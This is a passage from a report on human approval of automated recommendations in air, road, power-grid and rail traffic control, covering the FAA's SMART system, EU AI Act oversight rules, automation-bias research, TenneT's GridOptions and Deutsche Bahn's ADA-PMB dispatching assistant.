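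The panel did not rule out automation above this level, but said it must be designed to prevent controllers from losing vigilance, awareness of the situation, practical skill and teamwork. The design must also allow recovery from failure and offer a way to resolve the conflict if aircraft come too close. Most of these conditions concern the controllers, so good software performance is not enough to meet them, and a control room would have to show that its controllers would still cope.

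The panel also thought that when automation narrows the options to a few, and especially when it suggests just one, the operator should carry out the action by hand or by voice. This would encourage her to review what she is approving. A controller who reads an instruction aloud to a pilot has to take in the aircraft and the altitude, but she can click "accept" without reading either. Acting by hand or voice takes longer, which is tolerable for a flight plan but less so for an urgent conflict.

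Keeping a person in charge does not keep that person capable. The panel concluded that long use of automation for most functions risks eroding manual skills, so that operators react more slowly in emergencies that call for them. Safety then depends on the margin between two times:

margin = time available − time needed to recover

Suppose the software fails and a controller has three minutes to separate two aircraft but needs only two. If automation has allowed more traffic into the same airspace, she may have only two minutes, and if she is out of practice, she may need two and a half. She would then be 30 seconds short. The panel expected automation both to raise traffic density and to weaken skills. It also warned policy makers against relying on the median response time, since half of all responses will be slower.

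Requiring human approval permanently may not be enough by itself. A flow manager who has approved plans for ten years may no longer be able to draw one up, which would leave her with no alternative to a plan she rejects. The panel proposed recurrent training and systems designed so that recovery does not rely on skills likely to fade. It also suggested letting users adjust the degree of automation to their workload, partly to maintain their manual skills.

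### SMART, a planning system for American airspace

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, now has a large system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), that stays within the panel's limit. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), published on 22 June, announced a contract with the software company Air Space Intelligence for two products. One is a new technical backbone for the FAA's national Command Center, which balances the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace. SMART is an enhancement within it. The whole 12-year contract is worth $875 million, a figure that news reports often give as the price of SMART alone.

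SMART is designed to find problems before aircraft take off. According to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, airlines and the FAA often plan with different data and may not discover a clash until flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty, and predicts where there will be too many flights. Staff can then consider different routes or departure times hours or days ahead. The FAA calls it a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

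The FAA currently closes off bad weather in large rectangles, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, according to the fact sheet described in ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). The FAA hopes that a better picture of storms could keep some of those gaps open. If the forecast is wrong and a gap closes, pilots and controllers can still turn aircraft away, but they will have less time and more traffic to deal with than if nobody had planned to use the gap. A planning error can therefore make the job harder for the people responsible for safety, even though the software never gives an aircraft an instruction.

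A recommendation passes through several hands, which Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, sets out:

1. The software predicts congestion, say along a route that storms will narrow in the afternoon.
2. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and decide what to recommend.
3. They send the recommendation to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
4. The Command Center passes it to the air traffic facilities concerned.
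5. Managers at each facility decide whether to put it into effect.
6. Controllers handle the flights and keep them separated.

SMART is therefore in confirmation mode, with more checks than San Diego's road system had. The specialists can drop a poor idea before anyone else sees it, and local managers can decline one that seems sensible in Washington but doesn't suit their airspace that day. These checks are unlikely to be independent, because a local manager who knows that specialists and the Command Center have already looked at a plan has a reason to check it less carefully. More bad recommendations would then get through than the one in eight expected from three independent reviewers who each caught half of them.

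The chain also leaves unclear who makes the final decision. In *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, Airways Magazine reports that members of Congress asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a suggestion after their facility's managers have accepted it. The FAA's public description says that local leaders decide whether to accept suggestions. Controllers are responsible for separation, so they can refuse anything that would bring aircraft too close together, but they may have no say over a rerouting that only makes their sector busier.

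### The first results

The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026 for traffic over Washington's Reagan National and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington International. *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* (Daleo, 2026) had reported that the first deployment would focus on airspace above 24,000 feet, where aircraft are mostly between airports. On 10 November the FAA extended the system to all 22 en route centres, which control this kind of traffic nationwide.

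By then, the FAA said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. One flight from Tampa to Dallas arrived 42 minutes sooner. Over 50 days, SMART helped reroute between three and four flights a day and saved a total of about 30 hours of flying time and 14,400 gallons of fuel.

These figures suggest that some of the recommendations were useful. They omit the number of recommendations that specialists dropped or local managers declined, so readers cannot calculate an acceptance rate from them, let alone a catch rate. They also cover only the rerouted flights, and some other flights may have waited longer because of the change. The FAA's figures include no comparison with what experienced flow managers would have done without SMART on the same afternoons. Saving 10 minutes over the original flight plan's route would be much less impressive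 if staff would have spotted the shorter route anyway.

The results also don't directly measure safety. A system could save fuel on every flight it reroutes and still send too many of them through the same sector. To detect this, the FAA would have to track how busy the affected sectors became, how often controllers had to undo a rerouting, and whether aircraft came closer together than they should.

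### A wider area at the same level of automation

The FAA's November expansion widened the area SMART covers but did not raise its level of automation, since people still decide on each recommendation in Atlanta or Denver just as they did in Washington. The expansion therefore differs from the kind of step that supporters of staged adoption have in mind, although it resembles one. Coverage and automation are independent, since a system can cover a continent in confirmation mode or run a single ramp meter in automatic mode.

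Widening the area carries its own risks. Seven weeks of autumn weather around Washington are a poor guide to snow in Denver or summer storms over Florida. A faulty data stream can now affect recommendations for the whole country at once. If every centre produced reroutings at the Washington rate, the specialists would handle about 80 a day instead of three or four. Unless the FAA adds staff, each recommendation will get less attention, and approval will become a weaker check even though the procedure is unchanged.

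Members of Congress had objected even to the smaller version. On 9 October, 25 of them asked the FAA to suspend SMART around Washington until it answered their questions. They wanted to know whether the FAA had completed a signed safety risk document, whether it had skipped or shortened any reviews to meet the launch date, and how the software performed in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for expanding the system. If the 90 days began at launch, they would have ended on 20 December, 40 days after the national extension. Ryan notes that the FAA did not address the questions about testing and training when it announced the extension.

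The FAA has mainly replied that its staff review every recommendation and that local leaders may refuse it. The agency added in October that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the programme. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said a talk with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries. A week later, however, he signed the letter asking for a pause.

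The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), says that it had no part in SMART's design, testing or implementation. Before SMART, NATCA had testified to the Senate that it must stay involved in modernisation programmes as a collaborative partner. On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. They wrote that frontline safety staff had apparently had little or no input and only limited training. The Democrats also feared that the AI might invent safety-critical information or interfere with experienced controllers' decisions.

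This complaint weakens the FAA's reply. Approvers can catch errors only if they know what kinds to expect, and controllers who took part in testing would know more about this than managers who first encountered SMART through its recommendations. The right to refuse a recommendation is a weak safeguard if local decision-makers lack training and criteria for using it, and Airways Magazine found no public account of either.

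On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote again. They said they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the system before extending it, and asked what would keep air traffic control working if SMART failed. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against staff who warned about safety. They wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. If the reports of retaliation are true, they matter a great deal to the argument for human approval, because people who fear for their jobs will be slower to reject the software's recommendations.

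The second letter also mentioned the national ground stop of 13 November, when the FAA held departures for more than four hours. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing telecommunications equipment. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, as saying there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected the ground stop, because SMART is not connected to the systems controllers use to track aircraft.

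That separation also means that accepting a recommendation does not change a flight until staff carry it out, much as the 1998 panel advised. Automating SMART would therefore require new technical connections as well as a new policy, so it could hardly happen by accident. An accidental change might happen in a road system where one setting determines whether a lack of response counts as refusal or approval.

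Duffy has ruled that change out. When asked whether AI would replace controllers and manage the airspace, he answered "hell no", Travel Tomorrow reported. He has also called SMART "dumb AI". Such assurances respond to public anxiety and make human approval one of the terms on which people accepted the system. A future government that wanted to automate some decisions would have to revisit those terms openly. But a promise from one secretary does not bind the next, and Duffy's leaves room for SMART to adjust a few departure times by itself, since that would not replace any controllers.

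### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The supplier must build these measures into the system or specify which ones the organisation using it must carry out. Under Article 26, that organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

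The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. Software that detects smoke in a tunnel and closes the entrance would very probably qualify. Software that only adjusts green lights to shorten journeys probably would not, as long as conflict monitors prevent dangerous signals.

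Diversion software falls between the two. Its purpose is to reduce delay, but a bad recommendation can send lorries towards a low bridge. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people and are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A supplier could cite that wording to argue that its optimiser falls outside the list, and a regulator could reply that a bad diversion puts people and infrastructure at risk. Having an operator approve each diversion does not settle how the software is classified. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow preparatory task, but software that proposes the diversion itself is unlikely to meet that description.

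Air and rail traffic are not on the same list, and the Act affects them mainly through the laws that already govern those industries. When the European Commission writes new rules on AI safety components under the aviation regulation or the railway interoperability directive, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including human oversight. So Article 14 does not apply directly to a train dispatcher's optimiser, though it may to a motorway tool. Detailed demands on an air traffic system would come from aviation's own assurance guidance for AI.

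The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed high-risk uses. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the start to 2 December 2027 for those uses, which include road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a road authority buying diversion software today has about a year before Article 14 applies.

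Nothing in Article 14 makes every action wait for approval. It lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. A motorway control room could arrange most of it in automatic mode:

| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible arrangement in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Training on known weak spots, and a warning when detector data is missing |
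| Stay aware of automation bias | Regular practice with faulty recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | A notice giving the reason for each diversion |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A button that cancels the diversion |
| Interrupt the system | A stop control that returns signs and signals to a safe default |

The word "reverse" suggests that the system may act before an operator approves, because an operator can reverse only something that has already happened. The Act does require confirmation in one case. When a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, finds a match, at least two competent people must normally verify it separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required approval of individual results for road traffic too, but they did not.

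The Act therefore supports lasting oversight but not permanent confirmation of every recommendation. For some actions, such as changing signal timing, the difference is small because a cancel button gives the operator real control. But cancelling a diversion does not help a lorry that has already passed the sign and is heading for a low bridge. If operators could intervene only after that point, the control room would find it hard to call its oversight effective. It would have to keep lorries off such routes by a fixed rule or have someone check the diversion first.

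## The case against approving recommendations one by one

Approving a recommendation takes one click, but checking it properly may take several minutes. Critics doubt that operators will keep checking when nearly all the advice is good. Suppose that a system makes 60 recommendations per shift, that a proper check takes three minutes, and that one recommendation in 200 is bad. An operator who checks everything spends three hours of each shift on it, or ten hours for every bad recommendation. If she starts approving without looking, she will approve a bad recommendation only about once every three shifts on average.

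An operator who skips the checks gives little protection against a bad plan, but doing them all may take her longer than drawing up her own plan.

### Experiments with pilots and controllers

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. Air traffic control sent them clearances, which are instructions such as a new altitude or route, and the aircraft's automation needed the pilot's consent before carrying them out. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or step in. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially when short of time, and let the automation go ahead.

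How well pilots noticed a conflict depended on its type. An earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), distinguishes errors in the goal from errors in the implementation. A clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft has an impossible goal. In an implementation conflict, the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or does the job in a way the pilot doesn't want. The 757 pilots were particularly poor at noticing implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

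*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) describes how some flight computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. Deleting them is reasonable if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway, because controllers still expect it to keep to the limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, since they have no reason to look for it. In one simulator study, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed it among similar-looking numbers.

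A traffic operator could approve a diversion plan because she agrees with the detour shown on the map, without noticing that the plan also slows a ramp meter three exits upstream. Her approval would then cover a change she has not considered.

Distrust does not seem to solve the problem. In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. He attributed the misses mainly to pilots' inability to predict what the automation would do and to its poor feedback about its goals and actions. A sceptical operator who cannot tell what a plan will change will still struggle to check it.

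In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents nevertheless strongly preferred management by consent (the automation asks before acting), mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. Operators' support for confirmation mode is therefore weak evidence that it catches errors, and some may want to give it up when they are busiest.

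Air traffic controllers have shown a similar weakness with a different kind of aid. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced controllers software that warned of conflicts between aircraft in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots choose more of their own routes. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, where the software was inaccurate, controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

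This result is valuable because the experiment included a comparison with unaided work. Counting only the errors that operators catch with the software doesn't show whether they would have caught more without it. But the software pointed out conflicts and did not ask operators to approve a solution, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about confirmation mode.

Real incidents in Sweden provide similar evidence. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) looked for the causes of cases in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft came closer together than the rules allow, although the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that examining the conflicts shown by the tool may leave controllers less time to search for others. Similarly, a traffic operator who has to check a stream of recommendations could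 miss a second crash on camera while reviewing a proposed diversion.

### What makes checking fail

When errors are rare, people change how they look for them. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead check particular readings to confirm that the automation is doing what they expect. This works well until the automation does something they didn't think to check. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk about nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) describes a related error in which reviewers take the fact that a system flagged nothing as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may just be unable to detect the problem.

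The effort needed to correct a recommendation also affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many control room screens would, by default, also make correcting harder than accepting. Accepting a diversion takes one click, while changing it means choosing another route, rewriting three signs and perhaps phoning a city.

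Time pressure made the 757 pilots worse at finding conflicts. Research reviewed by Olson suggests this happens because hurried people use less information, give more weight to whatever seems most important, and settle on one strategy. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes conflicting earlier findings on time pressure and says the effect may depend on the task. Traffic control is more like flying a descent than examining a tissue slide, so time pressure would probably affect traffic operators as it did the pilots.

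A single recommended action can also override the information shown beside it. In an Ohio State University study, nurses saw an algorithm's recommendation as a solid red bar, accompanied in some conditions by explanations. The explanations had very little influence on how concerned the nurses were because the red bar overrode them, according to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*. *Augmented Visual Feedback* (2020) warns that people may blindly follow a suggested action even when missing or wrong sensor data makes it invalid.

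An operator can find a fault in a recommendation only if she has another view of the situation. In its air traffic example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that software that resolves conflicts may solve one and create another, or lack information the controller has. A screen that shows only the proposed heading and the conflict it removes would reveal neither problem. The controller needs to see the surrounding traffic and have time to examine it.

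Staff at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage electricity network, do much of this work. For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) watched eight operators across two half-shifts and talked with four of them. The operators constantly compared forecasts with live measurements, weather, market prices and maintenance schedules, which were on separate systems. They did this partly because they were responsible for the outcome. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur.

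In one case Koster observed, the load on part of the network rose to 110 percent although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator looked for the cause and prepared a backup plan. When the load reached 120 percent, he worked out two ways of rerouting the power, simulated both and found neither good enough. Koster concluded that this kind of checking takes a huge amount of time and mental effort, and the network stays at risk until someone finds a solution. He observed only one crew change, so the thesis is better evidence of what checking involves than of how often it goes wrong.

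### How often experts catch bad advice

Experts show less automation bias than the experiments above might suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had little reason to check carefully. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

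Control room operators are experts doing their own jobs, which supports human approval. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic controllers, also supports it. The controllers' tools were not always dependable, but their work was still safe because they knew where each tool could mislead them and how to work around it. Yet Olson and Sarter's pilots were also experts in a familiar aircraft. Expertise seems to help most when people can see what the system is doing and already know its weaknesses, and a new system that learns from data may meet neither condition.

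People also reject bad advice more often if they have already decided for themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined ten sets of decisions in which the AI was right 77 percent of the time. People rejected wrong advice in 80 percent of cases when it contradicted their first choice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public also gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice. Automation bias occurred in 4 to 9 percent of cases, depending on the group.

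An operator in confirmation mode usually sees the system's plan before she has made her own, so these figures may be too optimistic for her. The 80 percent figure also excludes cases where the person had made the same mistake as the AI and so saw nothing to reject.

*Beyond AI advice* compares this arrangement with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The second person rejected wrong AI answers in only 47 percent of cases. The method was still more accurate overall, because wrong advice that contradicted the first person was uncommon and people who only received advice rejected good answers too often. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that tests should measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors, since an operator who refuses every diversion catches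 all the bad ones but also rejects all the good ones.

A control room could not easily copy the method that uses a second person. Two good diversion plans can differ in a dozen signal timings, so the control room would have to define what counts as disagreement. It would also need another operator on the night shift.

### Showing several options and the evidence for each

Some researchers would stop asking people to accept or reject recommendations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a design called evaluative AI. The software can filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend one as the best. The person chooses an option to consider and asks for the evidence for and against it. A traffic operator might ask about the frontage road and learn that it has spare capacity, that a school on it lets out in ten minutes, and that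 one of its detectors has stopped reporting.

One way to present such evidence is to give each item a weight:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the option is right ÷ probability of the evidence if it is wrong)

If free-flowing traffic on the frontage road is four times as likely when a diversion will work as when it will not, it gets a positive weight in favour of the diversion. A missing detector reading might be equally likely either way, which gives it a weight of zero. A missing reading can still cause harm, but an operator who sees the zero knows that the software has no evidence from that detector about whether the diversion will work.

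*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this approach in two experiments. People using it made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. They followed wrong advice less often, but also ignored good advice slightly more. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), however, compared the approach with giving people no AI help and with giving them both recommendations and evidence. Showing evidence without a recommendation did not significantly improve decisions, and participants made little use of the evidence, so withholding a recommendation may not make people consider the evidence carefully.

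Leyli-abadi and colleagues present GridOptions, the tool at TenneT, as evaluative AI in a working control room. It looks for ways to relieve overloaded power lines by changing how lines connect inside substations, which redirects the current without building anything or paying a power station to produce less. The first version covered nine substations in one part of the network. Operators used it in the evening to plan the next day, and they could wait about an hour for results. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it works:

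1. The software makes a fast, approximate calculation of the power flows for every permitted arrangement of the substations at each time of day. It includes cases in which a component fails.
2. It discards arrangements that would overload a line and keeps those that would remain usable for longest.
3. It joins the remaining arrangements into strategies for the whole day. To do so it gives different weights to line loads, the number of switching actions and the complexity of the arrangement, and finds the cheapest sequence for each set of weights.
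4. It groups similar strategies and keeps the best few of each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
5. It checks those with the same detailed simulator that the control room already uses.

The operator sees a table of each strategy's highest line load at each time and the number of substations it would switch. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. She can open a strategy to see what would happen if a particular component failed. She may have to choose between a strategy that removes every overload but needs six switching actions and one that needs only two but leaves a line slightly overloaded for an hour.

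Simple strategies often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent and were better than those operators usually considered. But a new set of options every day risked overloading the operators mentally, because they had to understand each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. Long computing times were also a problem. TenneT therefore put the tool into service with a fixed shortlist. The software recalculates the effects of the same strategies each day, and engineers revise the list perhaps once a month after going through new strategies with the operators.

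The tool therefore moved much of the work of checking outside the shift. Operators study a strategy once, when they have time, and on the day they only need to decide whether it suits the forecast. The road agencies in Dallas did something similar when they agreed on their response plans in committee. However, a fixed list may lack the right response to an unusual problem.

Research on GridOptions has not shown that operators catch more errors when they choose between options than when they approve a single one. Viebahn and colleagues report lower line loads, which measure the quality of the strategies, but don't report how often operators rejected a bad strategy. When Koster visited, the tool was at an early stage, and operators compared its options with their own judgement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that operators should also be able to enter their own plans and compare them with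 the tool's options. That would encourage operators to think of a plan first, which seems to protect people from bad advice.

Trials in traffic control are at an even earlier stage. CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal, reports that the project behind Leyli-abadi and colleagues' work has demonstrated its framework for power, rail and air traffic in simulated environments.

### Automating a narrow function outright

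Another option is to automate the decisions that software can make reliably and leave the rest to people. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X comes close to this. It succeeds the equipment most airliners carry, which uses fixed rules and produces many needless alerts. Bianco argues in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit* that ACAS X settled whether AI belongs in air traffic management years before the dispute over SMART.

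Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory began by describing an encounter between two aircraft in terms of probabilities, since the system cannot know their exact positions or how a pilot will respond. They then gave a cost to each outcome, very high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alert. For every possible situation, a computer worked out the advice with the lowest total:

total cost = cost of the advice now + average cost of what may follow

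The result is a large table. In flight, the system estimates the current situation, looks it up in the table and tells the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. Engineers could build the table because the problem involves a few measurable quantities and a short list of actions. A citywide diversion involves far more of both, and nobody can list in advance every combination of crash, concert and roadworks.

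Bianco attributes the system's acceptance to its narrow limits and thorough testing. It acts only as a last resort and only for the length of one encounter, and it depends on the other aircraft carrying a transponder. Development and verification took about 15 years. American and European bodies completed the technical standard in 2018, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it in 2022, and operations in European airspace became possible in March 2025.

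ACAS X is only a partial example, because the pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre. But pilots do not evaluate its advice as an operator evaluates a diversion. They have only seconds to act, so they follow the advice even if it contradicts the controller. In practice, the decision is automated and the pilot carries it out, which is almost the reverse of confirmation mode.

Routine tasks in airport control towers may come closer to full automation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes a prototype assistant for controllers who run an airport remotely. It carries out repetitive tasks and takes certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. The controller watches for deviations from the normal pattern, such as an aircraft that fails to leave the runway.

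On the roads, closing a tunnel when several smoke detectors go off together would be a plausible candidate for automation, because the trigger is clear, the action is always the same, and delay is dangerous. Choosing where to send the tunnel's traffic afterwards is much less suitable. Dividing the work this way leaves operators with fewer recommendations to approve, but the control room also has to guard against them forgetting how to do the automated part.

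### Better displays, fewer approvals and deliberate errors

Defenders of human approval accept much of this evidence but blame the way control rooms ask for approval. If pilots miss a change because the screen hides it, designers can improve the screen. In *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) tested a display that made the software's conflict predictions easier to see, and feedback that used more than one sense. They wanted to draw controllers' attention back to the radar when messages to pilots diverted it. They found that integrated automation improved detection, which suggests that better displays can help, at least for finding conflicts between aircraft.

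Adding explanations is less promising. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People and the AI together were no more accurate than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that helps explain this result by showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A paragraph on why the software chose the frontage road still leaves the operator to check the road herself, whereas a live picture of it beside the "accept" button lets her see the flood in a second or two.

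The same review reports that people rely less on bad advice if they must make their own decision before seeing it. A flow manager planning tomorrow's traffic could do this for the most important decisions, but a traffic operator with a growing queue would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

Asking operators to approve fewer, more consequential recommendations would directly reduce their workload. Suppose that five of every 1,000 recommendations are bad, and that a rule picks out the 200 riskiest, including four of the five bad ones. The operator then reviews a fifth as many recommendations, and one in 50 of them is bad instead of one in 200. She has more time to check each one and more reason to do so. The remaining bad recommendation takes effect without review, so the rule must send her any that could be deadly, even if they are rarely wrong. In the survey, pilots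 were more willing to let automation act alone on less critical tasks, which suggests that users would accept this division. Neither Olson and Sarter nor Metzger and Parasuraman tested whether fewer approvals would lead to better checks.

Supervisors could also mix deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones and block them from reaching the signs or signals. Operators would then see errors often enough to keep expecting them, and supervisors could see which kinds they miss. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because an operator who learns to spot a detour through a closed road may still overlook an unexpected change to a ramp meter, which is closer to what the 757 pilots missed. The experiments with pilots and controllers did not test this kind of training, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for better displays.

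## Does confirming recommendations teach operators when to trust the system?

Operators who miss bad recommendations at first might learn to catch them with practice. Supporters of staged adoption count on this. Operators might instead get used to approving everything, or start ignoring the system after a run of poor suggestions.

Each outcome would change an operator's decisions in a different way:

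| Result of months of confirming | Good recommendations | Bad recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust | She approves more | She approves fewer |
| Habit | She approves more | She approves more |
| Rejection | She approves fewer | She approves fewer |

The acceptance rate adds the two columns together, so it can hide the difference between them. Suppose two dispatchers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad, and each approves 700. One approves 665 good ones and 35 bad ones, about what she would get by approving 700 at random. The other approves 695 good ones and 5 bad ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 70 percent, but their catch rates are 30 and 90 percent.

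### ADA-PMB, an assistant for German train dispatchers

Deutsche Bahn's infrastructure company, DB InfraGO, has run a system called ADA-PMB in confirmation mode for several years and has published an acceptance rate for it. The name is a German abbreviation for automatic dispatching assistance based on a model of railway operations. The system advises dispatchers, who in Germany oversee long stretches of line and pass their decisions to signallers, who each set routes in a smaller area.

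An earlier German system resolved conflicts between two trains at a time, using rules written with experienced staff. The control centres tested it for a year in 2011 and 2012 but never adopted it for dispatching. Solving one conflict this way can create another further down the line, so ADA-PMB considers all the trains in an area together.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) lists the conflicts that ADA-PMB handles: two trains need the same piece of track, a train has deviated from its timetable, or a planned route uses a closed track. ADA-PMB does not handle conflicts in which two journeys need the same vehicle or crew, partly because it lacks the data. A dispatcher who knows that a late train's driver is due to take out another service may therefore have a good reason to reject a recommendation that looks right on the screen.

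The software starts with a snapshot of the traffic and works out the routes and speeds available to each train. It then sets up a mathematical problem in which the main choices are each train's route, when it speeds up and slows down, and the order of trains on each section. A commercial solver has 60 seconds to find the combination with the least total delay at passenger stops, taking into account which trains have priority. As it searches, the solver also calculates a total delay that no plan can go below. If the best plan so far has 100 minutes of delay and this limit is 92, a better plan could save at most 8 minutes, a gap of 8 percent. ADA-PMB uses a plan only if the gap is 10 percent or less.

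Heuristics (simple rules of thumb) and machine learning help the solver finish in time by suggesting where to look. The heuristics reuse parts of the previous minute's solution that still fit. For trains where nothing fits, a model trained on past traffic predicts the speed pattern. In slides for a railway colloquium, Richta (2025) puts the improvement from this model at up to about 10 percent. Her team also tried predicting changes in train order with machine learning, but left it out because they saw no significant improvement. The solver can ignore any of these hints, so a bad one wastes time but cannot make a poor plan pass the 10 percent test.

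The company had a legal reason for limiting machine learning to this role. According to Richta, Rittner and Große (2022), in *Automatische Dispositionsunterstützung mit ADA-PMB*, it must treat all train operators equally and be able to show how it reached each decision. They considered most machine learning methods too opaque for that. A proof that a plan is nearly optimal is useful to a regulator, but it does not explain why the express in front of a dispatcher should wait. She needs that explanation to learn when the advice suits the situation.

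### From one Berlin line to four regions

Engineers developed the method from 2016 on recorded traffic between Offenburg and Basel. The first live trial began in October 2020 on the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway (Richta, 2023, *Automatische Dispositionsassistenz auf Grundlage Produktionsmodell Betrieb ADA-PMB für mehr Pünktlichkeit*). The S-Bahn was a fairly easy place to start because its trains all run at similar speeds. The trial covered five lines in the east of the city, with about 1,170 train journeys a day. ADA-PMB recommended which train should go first where lines merge, when to change tracks, and whether a terminating train should turn round at the platform or in a siding.

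The recommendations appeared as tiles on a web page, with the most urgent at the top. Each tile showed the place, the trains, the proposed action and the time left to arrange it with the signaller. Dispatchers could also give a thumbs up or thumbs down, voluntarily and anonymously. Anonymity probably makes the feedback more honest, but it means nobody can track whether an individual dispatcher's judgement improves over the months.

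Richta and colleagues describe the feedback from Berlin as constructive and positive, and say the staff accepted the system because they were involved early. The team kept in close contact with the dispatchers and quickly fixed early faults. The article doesn't report the number of thumbs up and thumbs down.

Recommendations on a separate screen take work to carry out. The dispatcher reads the recommendation, finds the same trains in the main control system and decides whether it is reasonable. If she agrees, she telephones the signaller. Zieger and Richta call this procedure unsatisfactory and write that it leads to recommendations going unused, especially under heavy stress with many conflicts, which is when the two researchers most want the system to help.

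DB InfraGO began the first trial with mixed traffic, between Frankfurt and Hanau, in November 2022. Express, regional and freight trains share this line, so deciding which should wait is harder than in Berlin. Trials around Stuttgart, Munich and elsewhere followed. Zieger and Richta explain that the company expanded in stages because it was unsure how well the program would perform and whether staff would accept it. On the line from Munich to Lindau, which joined in March 2025, signallers began to use the recommendations directly on stretches that no dispatcher supervises, so one person decides there instead of two.

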